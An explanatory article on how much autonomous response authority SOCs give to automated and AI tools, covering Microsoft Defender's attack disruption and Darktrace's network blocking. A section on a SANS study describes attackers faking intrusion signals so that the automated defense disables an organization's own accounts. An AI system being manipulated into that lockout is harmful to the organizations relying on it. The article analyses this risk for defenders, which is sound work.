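# Autonomous response authority given to AI tools in security operations centers

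## Security operations centers and the actions that stop an attack

A security operations center (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of the work is investigation, but stopping an attack requires response actions, which are changes such as cutting a computer off the network, stopping a program, or disabling an account. In early SOCs, analysts ordered each one by hand. Security vendors now sell products that carry out some response actions without waiting for a person, and a growing number of these products use AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses the next step and calls tools to carry it out. Response authority is permission to carry out response actions rather than only recommend them. How much of this authority an organization can sensibly give to software depends a good deal on what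 each action disrupts and how easily someone can reverse it.

### From event to response

In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency NIST defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. It defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardizes information or a system without lawful authority. A SOC spends most of its time working out which events belong to an incident.

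A security operations center gets its data from sensors, the security software on each computer that records programs starting, files opening and connections going out. The sensors send these records to a console, a control panel that usually runs in the vendor's cloud and lets an operator command every sensor. Together, the sensors and console make up an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product. Each customer has its own tenant, a separate environment within the vendor's cloud service. Responders can also act through the identity provider, the service that checks logins and controls which applications a person can use. Microsoft Entra ID is a common one.

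Part of a sensor often runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to memory, disk and network. From there the sensor can observe and block what other programs do, and ordinary programs cannot easily switch it off, but a fault there can crash the whole machine. According to Microsoft's Defender documentation, *Take response actions on a device*, cutting a Linux computer off the network requires a kernel with packet filtering enabled.

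An incident at QNET, a direct-selling company, shows the full sequence. Microsoft, whose Defender software ran on QNET's computers, published the timeline. A user opened a malicious file, probably from an email or a download. The file started mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows utility that attackers often abuse, which then fetched more code from an address the attacker controlled. That code ran at 09:23:20, and two separate detection engines raised alerts within the same second. Over the next 102 seconds, Defender correlated the alerts, found malicious code on one computer with no sign of spread, and selected isolation as the response. The isolation order went out at 09:25:16. The computer was off the network 12 seconds later, 128 seconds after detection, without any analyst taking part.

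This is a vendor's account of a success with its own product. The attacker's code had about two minutes to run before the isolation, which limited the attack but did not prevent it. Microsoft reports no malicious activity afterwards.

Without automation, analysts handle the steps between an alert and the order to act on it. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual staffing, in which first-tier analysts screen alerts and escalate the suspicious ones, and second-tier analysts investigate and carry out containment. The volume of alerts makes this work difficult, though estimates of that volume vary widely. The paper cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. *AgentSOC* (2026), a proposed design for an automated SOC, cites surveys that put the figure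 for large enterprises above 100,000 a day. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* reports a much lower figure from a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, commissioned by a seller of AI tools for SOCs. In that survey, only 27% of organizations received 500 or more alerts a day. Some of these figures probably count raw detections, and others the alerts that reach a person. In the 2026 survey, 60% of respondents also said they had ignored or never investigated an alert that later proved material.

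### What each action changes, and how to undo it

Isolation uses the sensor to cut a single computer's traffic, except for its link to the security service, so the SOC can keep inspecting the computer. The user loses access to shared files, internal applications and everything else that needs a network, although on Windows an operator can choose to leave Outlook and Teams working. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V can affect many users, because it cuts off every virtual machine on the server.

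An operator normally ends isolation with a release button in the console, but this can fail. Microsoft warns that computers behind web proxies might not recover from full isolation, and that computers that send all their traffic through a VPN cannot reach the Defender service once isolated. For Windows machines that stop responding, administrators can download a release script, which works on only one device and expires after three days.

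The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) notes in its guidance page *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025) that isolation stops an attacker from sending commands or moving to other machines, but may not stop malicious code that needs no live contact with the attacker. For example, ransomware already encrypting the local disk could continue. CISA also advises responders to find out what a computer does and who uses it before they isolate it. An automatic system has to get that information from an inventory, if the organization keeps a good one, or act without it.

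When an operator contains a suspect device, other protected computers refuse traffic to and from it, so containment is useful against a machine that has no sensor. In Defender, the order takes up to five minutes to reach the other computers, and it still applies if the device's address changes. The main hazard is containing network equipment such as a router that other machines use as their gateway, because connections then fail for all of them. The console warns of this beforehand. For critical servers, such as the domain controllers that hold a Windows network's accounts, Defender can block just particular ports and directions of traffic so that the server keeps working. Here too, an operator releases the device with a button in the console.

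Defender can also contain an account. Protected computers then refuse the account's network logins, file-sharing connections and remote-desktop sessions, and end remote sessions already open. The account stays valid at the identity provider. Only Defender's automatic system, not an analyst, can impose this restriction, and it can do so in seconds. The restriction lapses within five days. Lifting it sooner requires the Global Administrator role, which very few employees have and which Microsoft advises customers to reserve for emergencies.

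Ending a process stops a running program and cannot be undone. Anything the program held only in memory is lost, and someone has to start it again. Microsoft lists nine kinds of action that an operator can undo from the Defender console, and ending a process is not one of them. *Evict*, part of a vendor-neutral catalogue of defensive techniques from MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, includes the gentler alternative of suspending the process.

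Quarantine moves a file to a place where programs cannot run it. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a file*, it also ends any process running from the file and deletes associated data such as registry keys, the Windows settings that malware often uses to restart itself. One order can cover up to 1,000 computers, so quarantining a legitimate program by mistake disables it on all of them. Defender excludes files from Microsoft and from publishers it trusts, and shows a warning when a file is in wide use. An operator can restore the file from the console, or an administrator can run a command on each affected computer. The command restores every custom-blocked file that Defender quarantined on that computer in the previous 30 days, including any that were malicious.

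Disabling an account makes the identity provider block new logins across the organization, but existing access can continue for a time. After a successful login, the identity provider issues an access token, which applications accept as proof of the login, and a refresh token, which the application exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Entra's access tokens last an hour by default, and Microsoft acknowledges that an intruder who already holds one may keep using it until it expires. Entra also cannot directly cancel the session cookies that some applications issue for themselves. Continuous access evaluation, a newer Microsoft mechanism, shortens the delay to near real time in applications that support it. To undo the action, an administrator enables the account again and gives its owner a new password if responders reset the old one.

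Revoking a user's sessions cancels the refresh tokens but leaves the account working, so the user has to sign in again everywhere. This is a nuisance for one person but can disrupt a working day when done across a whole company, and CISA lists disruption among the risks in *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025). Responders don't need to reverse the action, because signing in restores access. However, an intruder who knows the password can also sign in again unless responders change it or disable the account.

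Blocking traffic means adding a rule to a firewall or to the sensors that refuses connections to or from a particular address. The rule also blocks access to any legitimate service at that address. Deleting the rule allows connections again.

Undoing any of these actions restores only the earlier setting. Releasing a server from isolation, for example, does not recover the orders it failed to process while offline.

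### Playbooks, models and AI agents

Software can issue the same isolation order using very different methods. The oldest is the playbook, a response procedure that people write in advance and software runs when set conditions hold. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *Microsoft Defender For Endpoint* playbook takes a device's identifier, name or address and isolates the device fully, unless the customer selects partial isolation. A playbook does the same thing every time, which makes it easy to audit but unable to handle situations its author did not anticipate.

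A statistical model tuned to trigger one action uses an estimate instead of a fixed condition. The decision at QNET came from such a model, and Defender then carried it out with an ordinary isolation playbook. Microsoft says that Defender isolates a device only when the model's confidence is above a threshold set to maintain 99% precision. Precision is the share of automatic actions taken against real attacks, so at 99% about one isolation in a hundred cuts off a computer that nobody had attacked. Precision does not count attacks that the model missed, so a model can achieve very high precision by acting rarely.

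An AI agent has more latitude because it chooses which evidence to gather next and can choose among several responses. *AgentSOC* ranks candidate actions with a score that balances how well each would contain the attack, how it would affect the business and what it would cost to execute. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) presents an agent that turns logs and alerts directly into a sequence of actions. According to the paper, general-purpose language models used for this job propose actions that look plausible but do not fit the case, and they lose track of earlier findings as an incident grows longer. To address these weaknesses, the paper has the model generate several candidate actions, simulate how recovery would go under each, and discard the bad ones.

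Elastic, a security software company, takes a simpler precaution. In its *From Alert Fatigue to Agentic Response*, an analyst asks an agent to isolate a computer. The agent works out which computer the analyst means, presents its plan, and starts a fixed workflow that isolates it. The language model never writes the command itself, so it cannot invent one, but it can still pick the wrong computer.

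Vendors apply the word "autonomous" to all of this. Microsoft writes that Defender "autonomously initiated" a playbook after its model reached a verdict, and Elastic's "Autonomous SOC" covers both agents and fixed workflows. Rapid7's *What Is an Agentic SOC?* describes "task-level autonomy, not full autonomy". Vectra AI, itself a vendor, compared eleven vendor definitions of a SOC run with AI agents and found no agreement on whether such a SOC was autonomous. A buyer can learn little from the word on a product page about what makes the decision, and nothing about whether a person has a chance to stop it.

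### Four levels of authority

For that, it helps to ask where a person comes in.

1. Recommend. The software proposes an action and a person carries it out. A monitoring system flags an account as suspicious and suggests a new password, and an analyst resets it.
2. Act after approval. The software prepares the action and holds it. An automated workflow detects malware on a critical server, and an analyst confirms the isolation before it happens.
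3. Act and let a human reverse it. The isolation at QNET belongs here: Defender cut off the computer first, and an analyst could release it afterwards.
4. Act with no routine review. Once an administrator has put a file on Defender's block list, sensors stop it wherever it turns up. Microsoft notes that these blocks do not appear in the file's record of actions, although the alerts remain visible in the general queue.

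The level of autonomy depends on the action and its target, so one product can operate at several levels at once. It might isolate a laptop immediately but wait for approval before isolating a payroll server.

Mohsin and colleagues propose a similar scale with five levels, adapted from the one for self-driving cars; apart from their starting point of fully manual work, it matches these four fairly closely. They also offer a formula for how much autonomy (A) a task should have:

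A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, while λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. If complexity and risk are both 0.8, each weight is one half and trust is 0.5, A is 0.6, which falls in the paper's range for action with human approval. If trust rises to 0.9, A becomes 0.92, in the range for minimal oversight, although the risk has not changed. At full trust, risk has no effect on A. The formula also has no term for whether anyone can reverse the action, which seems a serious omission because some mistakes delay a user by ten minutes while others stop a company's servers.

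Reversal also depends on someone being there to review the action. If software isolates a computer at three in the morning and the first analyst arrives at nine, the computer stays isolated for at least six hours unless a timer releases it sooner. Microsoft built such a timer into the isolation playbook that ran at QNET.

Most organizations that use AI in their SOCs still do not let it respond to attacks by itself. In the survey that Vectra AI reports, 44% of the teams using AI let it recommend actions for a person to execute, and 13% confine it to reading and sorting alerts. About 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself, and 13% also let it carry out medium-risk ones. Respondents presumably decided for themselves what counted as low risk.

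## Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption

More than half of the AI-using teams in Vectra AI's survey did not let AI carry out any response action. By contrast, Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption, which cuts off computers and accounts during an attack, runs by default for customers with the necessary licences and sensors. According to Microsoft, those licences range from the Microsoft 365 E5 plan to Defender for Business, so both small and large firms can have the feature. A customer who wants the alerts without any automatic action has to open a support case and explain why, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*.

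This is the best-documented example of response authority that is on by default, although Microsoft wrote nearly all of the documentation.

### How Defender reaches a verdict

An intrusion usually leaves weak signs in several places. For example, an account might log in from an unfamiliar machine, the machine might scan the network for shared folders, and someone might try to switch off a server's antivirus software. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, so Defender starts by correlating signals from computers, identity systems, email, collaboration tools and cloud applications, and grouping those that seem to belong to one attack into a single incident.

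Next it identifies the computers and accounts that the attacker controls and is using to spread. Microsoft's engineers call this incriminating an asset. Finally, Defender acts against the incriminated assets. It bases its verdict on the whole incident, whereas older protections block one known sign of an attack, such as a particular malicious file. A single incident can therefore lead to action against a dozen or more accounts and machines.

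Microsoft names four kinds of model behind these verdicts. Graph models represent items such as accounts, computers and logins as points and links, which helps show, for example, whether an account is moving through the network as an intruder would. Boosted decision trees combine many small sets of yes-or-no tests, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Neural networks learn patterns from examples without anyone writing the tests. Small language models are smaller versions of the models that run chatbots. Microsoft trains and tunes them all on data from its security products, its intelligence about attackers, and past incidents at customers. It does not say which model handles which decision, so outsiders can't tell how much the system relies on a language model to interpret events.

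These models have much less freedom than the AI agents described earlier. They assess what the attacker controls, and the response comes from a fixed list. Microsoft also tests each new detector in audit mode before deploying it gradually, and its staff watch for anomalies around the clock.

### What Defender can cut off

Device containment works even on machines without sensors, where attackers often prefer to operate, because the other protected computers block their traffic. It is less useful when the suspect machine is away from those computers. trackr.live's independent analysis, *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), gives the example of a compromised laptop on a coffee-shop network, which has no protected computers to block its traffic.

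Some machines are so far outside the IT department's control that Defender has not identified them. Defender can still contain their IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network. In April 2025, *Automatic attack disruption* (Sharon, 2025) announced wider containment for such "shadow IT" and for critical servers.

User containment, which Microsoft introduced in October 2023, applies a similar method to accounts. Every protected computer receives a policy to refuse the contained account and enforces it locally. Microsoft chose this design because Windows networks usually keep their accounts in Active Directory, a database on the domain controllers, and an attacker who has taken over a domain controller can override a decision to disable an account there. The attacker can't override containment in the same way, because each computer refuses the account even if it is enabled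 in Active Directory. According to Microsoft, this works even against a domain administrator, whose account normally gives access to everything on the Windows network.

Besides refusing logins and file access, the protected computers can filter remote procedure calls, which are requests sent from one Windows machine to another to perform a task. Attackers use these calls to steal passwords and start programs remotely. Defender combines restrictions differently depending on the attack, and Microsoft says it tries to keep the account usable for normal business.

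Defender can also disable a user's account, which is a blunter measure. It disables an Active Directory account through a sensor on a domain controller. By default, that sensor uses LocalSystem, a built-in Windows account with almost unlimited rights on the machine. If the organization synchronizes the user's account to Entra ID, Defender disables it there too. If the account exists only in Entra ID, an application managed by Microsoft disables it. Microsoft warns customers to look for scripts of their own that regularly re-enable every current employee's account, because such a script could give an attacker back a disabled account during the attack.

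Microsoft is extending these powers beyond its own identity systems. Previews cover Okta (a competing identity service) and the identity system of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Both connect through Sentinel, Microsoft's product for collecting security logs. An August 2026 Microsoft notice describes response actions on accounts at supported third-party identity providers and business applications. Either an analyst or attack disruption can start these actions.

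Automatic isolation, which Defender used at QNET, is the newest action and entered preview in May 2026. Containing a user often stops an attacker who depends on stolen passwords, but Microsoft reports a growing number of serious incidents that begin with malicious code on the computer. That code can keep running and communicating after the user's account stops working. Isolation stops that communication without relying on other computers.

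Microsoft limits automatic isolation to workstations, the computers that employees use directly. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the isolation lifts after a defined window unless an operator releases the machine sooner. If the computer is offline when the order goes out, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, according to trackr.live's summary of Microsoft's documentation. The same summary says that any program or address a customer has exempted from isolation also stays connected during automatic isolation, which administrators could easily miss. An exemption from years ago for a backup tool would still apply, and a long list of exemptions would leave an intruder more connections to use.

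### Narrower limits for domain controllers

Fully isolating a domain controller could stop everyone in the company from logging in, which may be worse than many attacks. Leaving it alone is also dangerous. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breached a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, in which people direct the intrusion step by step. In more than 35% of cases, a domain controller was the main machine spreading the ransomware.

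As a compromise, Defender uses the narrower blocking described earlier and tailors it to each server's role. It can let a domain controller keep checking logins but stop it from, for example, encrypting files on other machines. trackr.live lists two other roles that Defender treats this way: DNS servers, which translate names into network addresses, and DHCP servers, which assign addresses to machines. The approach depends on Defender correctly identifying each server's role, so trackr.live advises customers to check that their important servers have the right label.

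Microsoft illustrates this with an attack on a small or medium-sized manufacturer. The attacker took over a domain controller and created two domain administrator accounts. When the attacker tried to run ransomware on the domain controller, Defender contained one of the new accounts, a stolen administrator account and the computer the attacker was working from. It did not contain the second new account because the attacker had not used it yet. The attacker then logged in with that account and began encrypting other machines over the network. Defender contained the account and restricted the domain controller, which Microsoft reports blocked the encryption on every targeted machine with a Defender sensor.

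### Predictive shielding

If Defender acts only on accounts that someone has already misused, an intruder with fifty stolen passwords can lose one account and log in with another, as the manufacturer's spare administrator account shows. Predictive shielding, which Microsoft released in preview in November 2025, restricts accounts and computers that the attacker seems likely to use next.

To make the prediction, Defender compares the observed attack with a map of the organization that shows which accounts and computers connect to each other, what permissions the accounts have, and which weaknesses remain unfixed. It then identifies the assets the attacker can reach and ranks the likely paths, using patterns from past incidents and knowledge of particular attackers' tools. For example, if someone steals passwords from a server's memory, Defender can identify which administrators recently used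 that server and restrict their accounts in advance.

Predictive shielding has three actions. Proactive user containment blocks new sessions for an exposed account but leaves existing sessions open, so an administrator who is already working may notice nothing until the next login. Safe-boot hardening prevents a computer from restarting in Safe Mode, a reduced mode of Windows that attackers use to get around security software. Group Policy hardening temporarily stops computers from accepting new policies through Group Policy, the Windows mechanism administrators use to send settings to many computers at once. This presumably delays legitimate changes as well as malicious ones, which is one reason Microsoft does not leave the hardening on permanently.

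It is hard to say what would count as a mistake in predictive shielding. If Defender restricts an account that nobody then attacks, the restriction may have been unnecessary, or it may have made the attacker go elsewhere. Microsoft says that its principles for establishing confidence in attack disruption also apply to predictive shielding, but it does not explain how it would score a prediction when acting on it can prevent the predicted attack.

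Microsoft's documentation from mid-2026 gives the following status for each action.

| Action | What enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Other protected computers | Generally available |
| Contain IP address | Other protected computers | Preview |
| Contain user | All protected computers | Generally available |
| Disable user | Active Directory or Entra ID | Generally available |
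| Disable user in Okta or AWS | The outside identity service | Preview |
| Isolate device | The sensor on the workstation itself | Preview since May 2026 |
| Proactive user containment | Protected computers | Generally available since March 2026 |
| Group Policy and safe-boot hardening | The computers at risk | Preview |

### Exclusions and reversal

Customers can exempt individual user accounts, IP addresses and groups of devices from automatic action. Microsoft advises against all three, saying that exempt assets are easier to attack. Exempting a group of devices also turns off Defender's automated investigations on those devices.

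Each device group has an automation level, and Microsoft's setup instructions state that attack disruption acts without approval even at the intermediate "semi" levels. These levels have names such as "require approval for all folders", so a cautious administrator might reasonably choose one expecting to approve every action beforehand. Only the "no automated response" setting stops attack disruption for the group.

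In June 2024 a customer, mtcsb (2024), asked on Microsoft's forum how to deploy Defender for Identity for detection only (*Disable Defender for Identity Automation*). The customer had found no switch to disable all automated response and no way to exclude users except by adding them to a list one at a time. Microsoft now describes a full opt-out through a support case, but this is much slower than using a switch in the console, and few customers probably look for it.

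Microsoft promises that the security team can undo every automatic action, but warns that releasing a computer or account too early may let the attacker resume. Checking whether an action was still in force used to be harder than undoing it, because Defender's main log records that an action happened but not whether it still applies. In April 2026, Microsoft added a status column, in preview, to show this. The column can read "No status" when Defender cannot retrieve the status.

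### Attacks that Defender interrupted

Microsoft has published several accounts of real attacks. It chose the cases and judged what would have happened without Defender, so the accounts are better evidence of what attack disruption can do than of how often it succeeds. Microsoft also makes some useful admissions in them.

In early June 2023, attackers using the Akira ransomware broke into an industrial engineering company. They were active on a Sunday evening, when few analysts are likely to be working, and mostly used machines without Defender sensors. Defender's tamper protection stopped them from disabling the security software, and Defender flagged an account they were using as compromised. About half an hour after the activity began, they used that account to try to encrypt files on other computers over the network, but the protected computers refused the connections. The attackers tried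 again later that day with other stolen accounts, and according to Microsoft this failed too. Microsoft's claim covers only the protected computers, since a machine without a sensor has nothing to block such connections.

Two months later, attackers broke into a medical research lab. At about 4:00 on a Friday morning they reset the password of a dormant domain administrator account, and within minutes they were scanning the network for shared folders. They then opened a remote session on a database server and started stealing passwords there. Defender contained the account before the attackers could spread further, but they stayed connected because user containment could not yet end open remote sessions, only block new ones. The lab's SOC had to end the attackers' sessions on two servers and disable the account in Active Directory. Microsoft added the ability to end open sessions the following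 month.

In a less flattering case from June 2025, an attacker entered a public-sector organization through a flaw in a web server and gained full control of that machine. Within 24 hours the attacker was copying the password data for all of Active Directory. Microsoft acknowledges that by then it was no longer feasible to prevent the compromise of the whole domain. The attacker then gained access to mailboxes across the organization. Defender's attack disruption blocked an administrator account only after that.

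The attacker came back weeks later with new tools. Each time Defender disrupted an account, the attacker switched to another. The attacker got into at least 14 servers by trying common or reused passwords across many accounts. Microsoft turned on predictive shielding partway through the campaign, and Defender began to restrict exposed accounts, including at least one with the highest administrative rights, before the attacker used them. The attacker looked for other sources of passwords with diminishing success, and the campaign ended on July 28, 2025.

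Microsoft presents this as a before-and-after comparison. The timing is suggestive, but this is a single case, and other things could have changed between June and late July, such as the organization's own defences and the attacker's interest. The first half of the comparison is stronger evidence than the second. It shows that disruption starting after a mass password theft can slow an attacker for weeks without removing them.

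The Group Policy case of March 2026 tested predictive shielding against ransomware. The target was a large educational institution with about 2,000 or more devices, including 33 servers and 11 domain controllers. The attacker already held a domain administrator account when the visible activity began, and Microsoft never learned how the attacker got it. On the second day, Defender disrupted five compromised accounts and blocked thousands of login and access attempts, but the attacker still had other accounts.

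On the fifth day, the attacker used Group Policy to send out settings that would turn off Defender's protections. This triggered an alert, and Defender hardened the reachable computers against new policies. According to Microsoft, the hardening protected about 85% of devices from the settings, which implies that some of the others accepted them. About ten minutes after creating the first policy, the attacker created a second one to install ransomware, but no computers were encrypted this way.

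The attacker was also encrypting machines directly over the network, and some of this succeeded before Defender contained the accounts involved. Microsoft gives the protection rate as roughly 97%, but in one place this is a share of the attempted encryption activity and in another a share of the devices the attacker tried to encrypt. Microsoft also writes that Defender saved 700 devices. If those 700 are the 97%, about 22 others were encrypted, though Microsoft says only that the number was limited. This was surely a much better outcome for the institution than losing hundreds of machines, but the encryption came four days after Defender raised its first alerts.

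### The meaning of 99% confidence

Microsoft responds to worries about automatic action mainly by citing its confidence in Defender's containment actions, which it puts at "99% or higher" based on data from live use. Microsoft uses this figure to mean the precision of its detectors, or the share of their detections that are correct. The figure does not measure the share of attacks that Defender catches, nor does it mean that any given customer can be 99% sure of each decision.

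If Defender takes 1,000 automatic actions, and actions go wrong as often as detections do, then at 99% precision about 990 of them hit real attacks and about 10 hit computers or accounts that no attacker was using. Microsoft claims 99% "or higher", so 10 is the most to expect if the claim holds. That may well be acceptable, because ten employees losing network access for an hour does far less harm than one company losing its servers to ransomware. But the ten mistakes might include a hospital's medication system or a factory's only scheduling computer.

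Precision doesn't account for missed attacks, so a tool with high precision can still miss most of them. If each of the 990 correct actions stopped a different attack, Defender would have stopped 99% of attacks had customers suffered 1,000 in that period, but 10% had they suffered 9,900. Its precision would be 99% in both cases. Microsoft's explanation of its confidence figure doesn't include Defender's recall, which is the share of real attacks it catches.

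Average precision across all customers may also differ greatly from the precision for a particular customer. Suppose one company receives 20 of the 1,000 actions and 4 of them are wrong, perhaps because its administrators use remote tools in ways that resemble an intrusion. If 6 of the other 980 actions are wrong, overall precision is still 99%, but for this company it is 80%. Even a typical customer should expect a mistake eventually. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong action is 18% after 20 actions and 63% after 100.

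It is also generous to assume that wrongful actions are independent, because Defender evaluates whole incidents and one mistaken verdict could affect many accounts at the same company at once. Ten wrongful actions spread across ten companies are mostly a nuisance, but ten at one company might affect everyone who could fix the problem.

Microsoft itself classifies each detection as true or false, using machine-learning outputs, correlation across its products, and review by its own experts. This is a sensible way to process a very large number of incidents, but if the classification relies on the same kind of evidence as the original verdict, it could repeat some of the original errors. trackr.live noted in 2026 that Microsoft had published no overall false-positive rate for customers' deployments.

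The figure has also changed. In April 2025 Microsoft wrote that Defender disrupts ransomware in an average of three minutes and acts only when "more than 99.99% confident" that an attack is present. A customer would then expect fewer than one wrongful action in 10,000, compared with up to 100 in 10,000 under the later figure. The two figures may measure different things, because the earlier one covers only ransomware and Microsoft did not define it. A buyer deciding what to exclude would need to know which figure applies.

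### Setting off the response on purpose

Microsoft measures precision on ordinary customer data, in which attackers generally want to avoid detection. An attacker who wants Defender to react poses a different problem. Enriquez (2026) studied this problem in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* for the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. The title refers to a technique in which an attacker produces signs of an intrusion convincing enough to make the defensive system shut out its own organization.

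Enriquez, a student at the institute, built a hybrid test network, partly on local servers and partly in the cloud, with 18 user accounts. He then simulated a human intruder across several of the accounts until Defender's confidence level passed its threshold for action. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Defender disabled all 18 Active Directory accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and that nobody could get into the domain.

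The careful treatment of domain controllers would not necessarily help here, because a server that can still check logins is of little use when every account on it is disabled. The accounts could also be hard to restore. Defender disables the Entra ID copy of a synchronized Active Directory account too, so a security team that signs in to the Defender console with such accounts could lose access to the controls for restoring them. A cloud-only administrator account would be one way back in, provided Defender had not disabled it as well.

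The test shows that this can happen, but it is weak evidence of how easily it would happen elsewhere, because a network of 18 accounts is very small. In a company with 20,000 employees, an attacker would have to make far more accounts look compromised to lock everybody out, and Microsoft's staff might notice the burst of activity and intervene. The attacker must also already be inside the network with some control over several accounts, and could do plenty of other damage from there. However, an attacker doesn't need to disable everyone. Most companies have few administrator accounts, and Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that attackers could use features like this, if left unconfigured, to disrupt those accounts and delay the response.

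An attack of this kind might not lower Defender's precision, because disabling an account that an intruder is using counts as a correct action. Defender could lock out an entire IT department this way, and each disabled account would count as a true positive. The harm comes from the combined effect of the actions, while precision measures each detection separately. Enriquez similarly criticizes threshold-based systems, which in his view do not consistently account for how their actions affect the system as a whole. He recommends safeguards that take an account's privileges into account, along with system-wide limits. One such limit might prevent automatic action from disabling the last working administrator account.

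Defender's automatic actions can confuse analysts even when no one is trying to cause confusion. Enriquez describes an incident from the spring of 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a fraudulent website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins across multiple computers. The analysts did not realize these changes were automatic and took them for signs that an attacker was spreading through the company. The matter reached the security leadership as an emergency before someone worked out the cause. Defender's detection was correct, and its response seems to have worked. The disruption arose because people had not been told what their software was doing, a problem that more precise detection would not fix.

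Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but a spokesperson told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on because even a few extra minutes can make an attack much more damaging. The spokesperson recommended targeted exclusions over opting out completely, and said customers can see and reverse every action.

That advice leaves the customer with a hard choice about administrator accounts. Excluding one or two from automatic action guarantees that somebody can still get in after a mass lockout, whether an attacker or a faulty verdict caused it. But intruders want those accounts most, and attack disruption will not stop an intruder who steals one. A company could reduce the risk by reserving the excluded accounts for emergencies, keeping their passwords offline, and having an analyst investigate any login at once, though this last precaution again requires someone to be on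 duty overnight.

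## Darktrace and automatic changes to network and firewall rules

Darktrace, a British security company, sold software that could act on network traffic by itself years before vendors began building security tools on language models. The product was first called Antigena, and in a white paper Darktrace (2018) described it as the first proven autonomous response technology for large organizations. The company then counted more than 7,000 deployments of its wider platform, though some of these may not have included Antigena.

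Defender acts mainly through sensors on computers, whereas Darktrace watches the traffic between machines. Darktrace can therefore respond to threats on cameras, printers and other equipment that can't run a sensor. But it has little evidence of malicious code that stays on one computer without using the network.

### How Darktrace recognizes abnormal traffic

Darktrace's software learns what the company calls a "pattern of life" for each user and device. A laptop's pattern might include the servers it usually contacts, the hours it is active and the amount of data it sends. The software also groups similar devices, so it can compare a laptop with its peers as well as with its own past. It learns these patterns on the customer's network. This took about two weeks at AAA Washington, a US motoring club, according to Darktrace's *Keep the car running*.

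A deviation is behavior that is rare by these standards. Darktrace's *Stop the clock* describes a device that downloaded a file from a server no other device in the company had contacted. The software rated the connection "100% rare" and raised an alert during the download. It didn't need to match the file to a known signature, which is the main attraction of this approach because new malware doesn't have one.

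But rare behavior is often innocent, such as when a company connects to a new payroll provider's server for the first time or an engineer fixes a fault at midnight. The software could also miss an intruder who was already active during the learning period, because that activity could become part of the normal pattern. Darktrace's product page has no precision figure comparable to Microsoft's, so it is hard to tell how often the software blocks legitimate work.

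### How it blocks a connection

Darktrace limits the harm from mistakes by offering responses narrower than isolating a device. If a device behaves suspiciously toward a shared folder, the software may block only port 445, which Windows file sharing uses. It can also block one connection and all later ones that match it, or all of a device's incoming or outgoing traffic. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it may start with a light response and escalate as the attacker changes tactics.

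Darktrace's most distinctive option is to enforce the "pattern of life", which lets a device keep doing what it normally does and blocks everything else. If the software has made a mistake, most of the user's work continues, but an employee trying to reach a new payroll provider is blocked because the connection is new.

A network sensor often receives only a copy of the traffic, so it can't stop a connection by refusing to pass it on. It can instead send a reset, a message in the TCP protocol that tells a computer to drop the connection. Stellar Cyber's *ATH Example*, which documents another vendor's product, describes sending resets to both ends. UDP, a simpler protocol common in video calls, has no equivalent message. Darktrace's blocking seems to have a similar limit, because Darktrace advertises that connecting its software to Cisco firewalls extends blocking to UDP.

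Jamie Moles, of the network security company ExtraHop, argues that resets may work only temporarily, because a program can reconnect. He prefers to have the network sensor trigger a firewall or EDR product, which can keep the connection closed. Darktrace's software can also do this, by telling a firewall to block particular addresses or by having Defender or CrowdStrike, another EDR product, isolate a computer. With Cisco firewalls, it can block addresses without human approval.

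A connector from the firewall maker Fortinet also lets other software order a Darktrace response against a chosen device. A playbook could use Darktrace to block a device that Darktrace's own model classifies as normal. Anyone reviewing who can block traffic would have to check these connections as well as Darktrace's settings.

### Human confirmation and autonomous operation

Darktrace's software can run in human confirmation mode, where it recommends a response and waits for an operator to approve it, or in active mode, where it responds by itself. Darktrace offers both modes through a phone app, so the operator needn't be at a desk. Customers can also restrict autonomous response to certain hours, devices or events. For example, a company could let the software act alone at night but exclude its factory controllers.

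Darktrace says that many organizations start with human confirmation and switch to full autonomy within weeks. AAA Washington, which described itself as risk-averse, started with human confirmation. Darktrace advertises its response actions as available "as standard", with no scripting required, but doesn't say on its product page which mode a new installation starts in, so it's unclear what the tool may do if the customer changes no settings.

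Darktrace also reports that 85% of its customers deploy detection and autonomous response together. That figure could include customers who approve every action by hand, so it doesn't measure how many let the software act unattended. The only figure for actual automatic responses on the same page comes from one US municipality, where the software responded autonomously to 58% of incidents.

Darktrace's *To be XOR not to be* describes what can go wrong with human confirmation. A customer's device was infected with XorDDoS, malware that uses infected machines to flood targets with traffic. Darktrace's software was in human confirmation mode and nobody acted in time, probably because it was early morning and the staff weren't online yet. Darktrace detected hundreds of thousands of connections to the attacker's servers before the customer removed the device from the network.

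In autonomous mode, the software would have blocked all the device's outgoing connections for an hour after an early suspicious download. Darktrace claims this would have "entirely prevented" the attack. The block would surely have helped, but the malware kept trying to connect even after the device was quarantined, so it would probably have tried again when the hour ended. The software would then have had to block it again, or a person would have had to clean the device.

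The block lasted one hour in this case, which may not be the general default. A short time limit, like the timer on Defender's automatic isolation, ends a mistaken block even if nobody notices the mistake.

### Temporary blocks, block lists and standing policy

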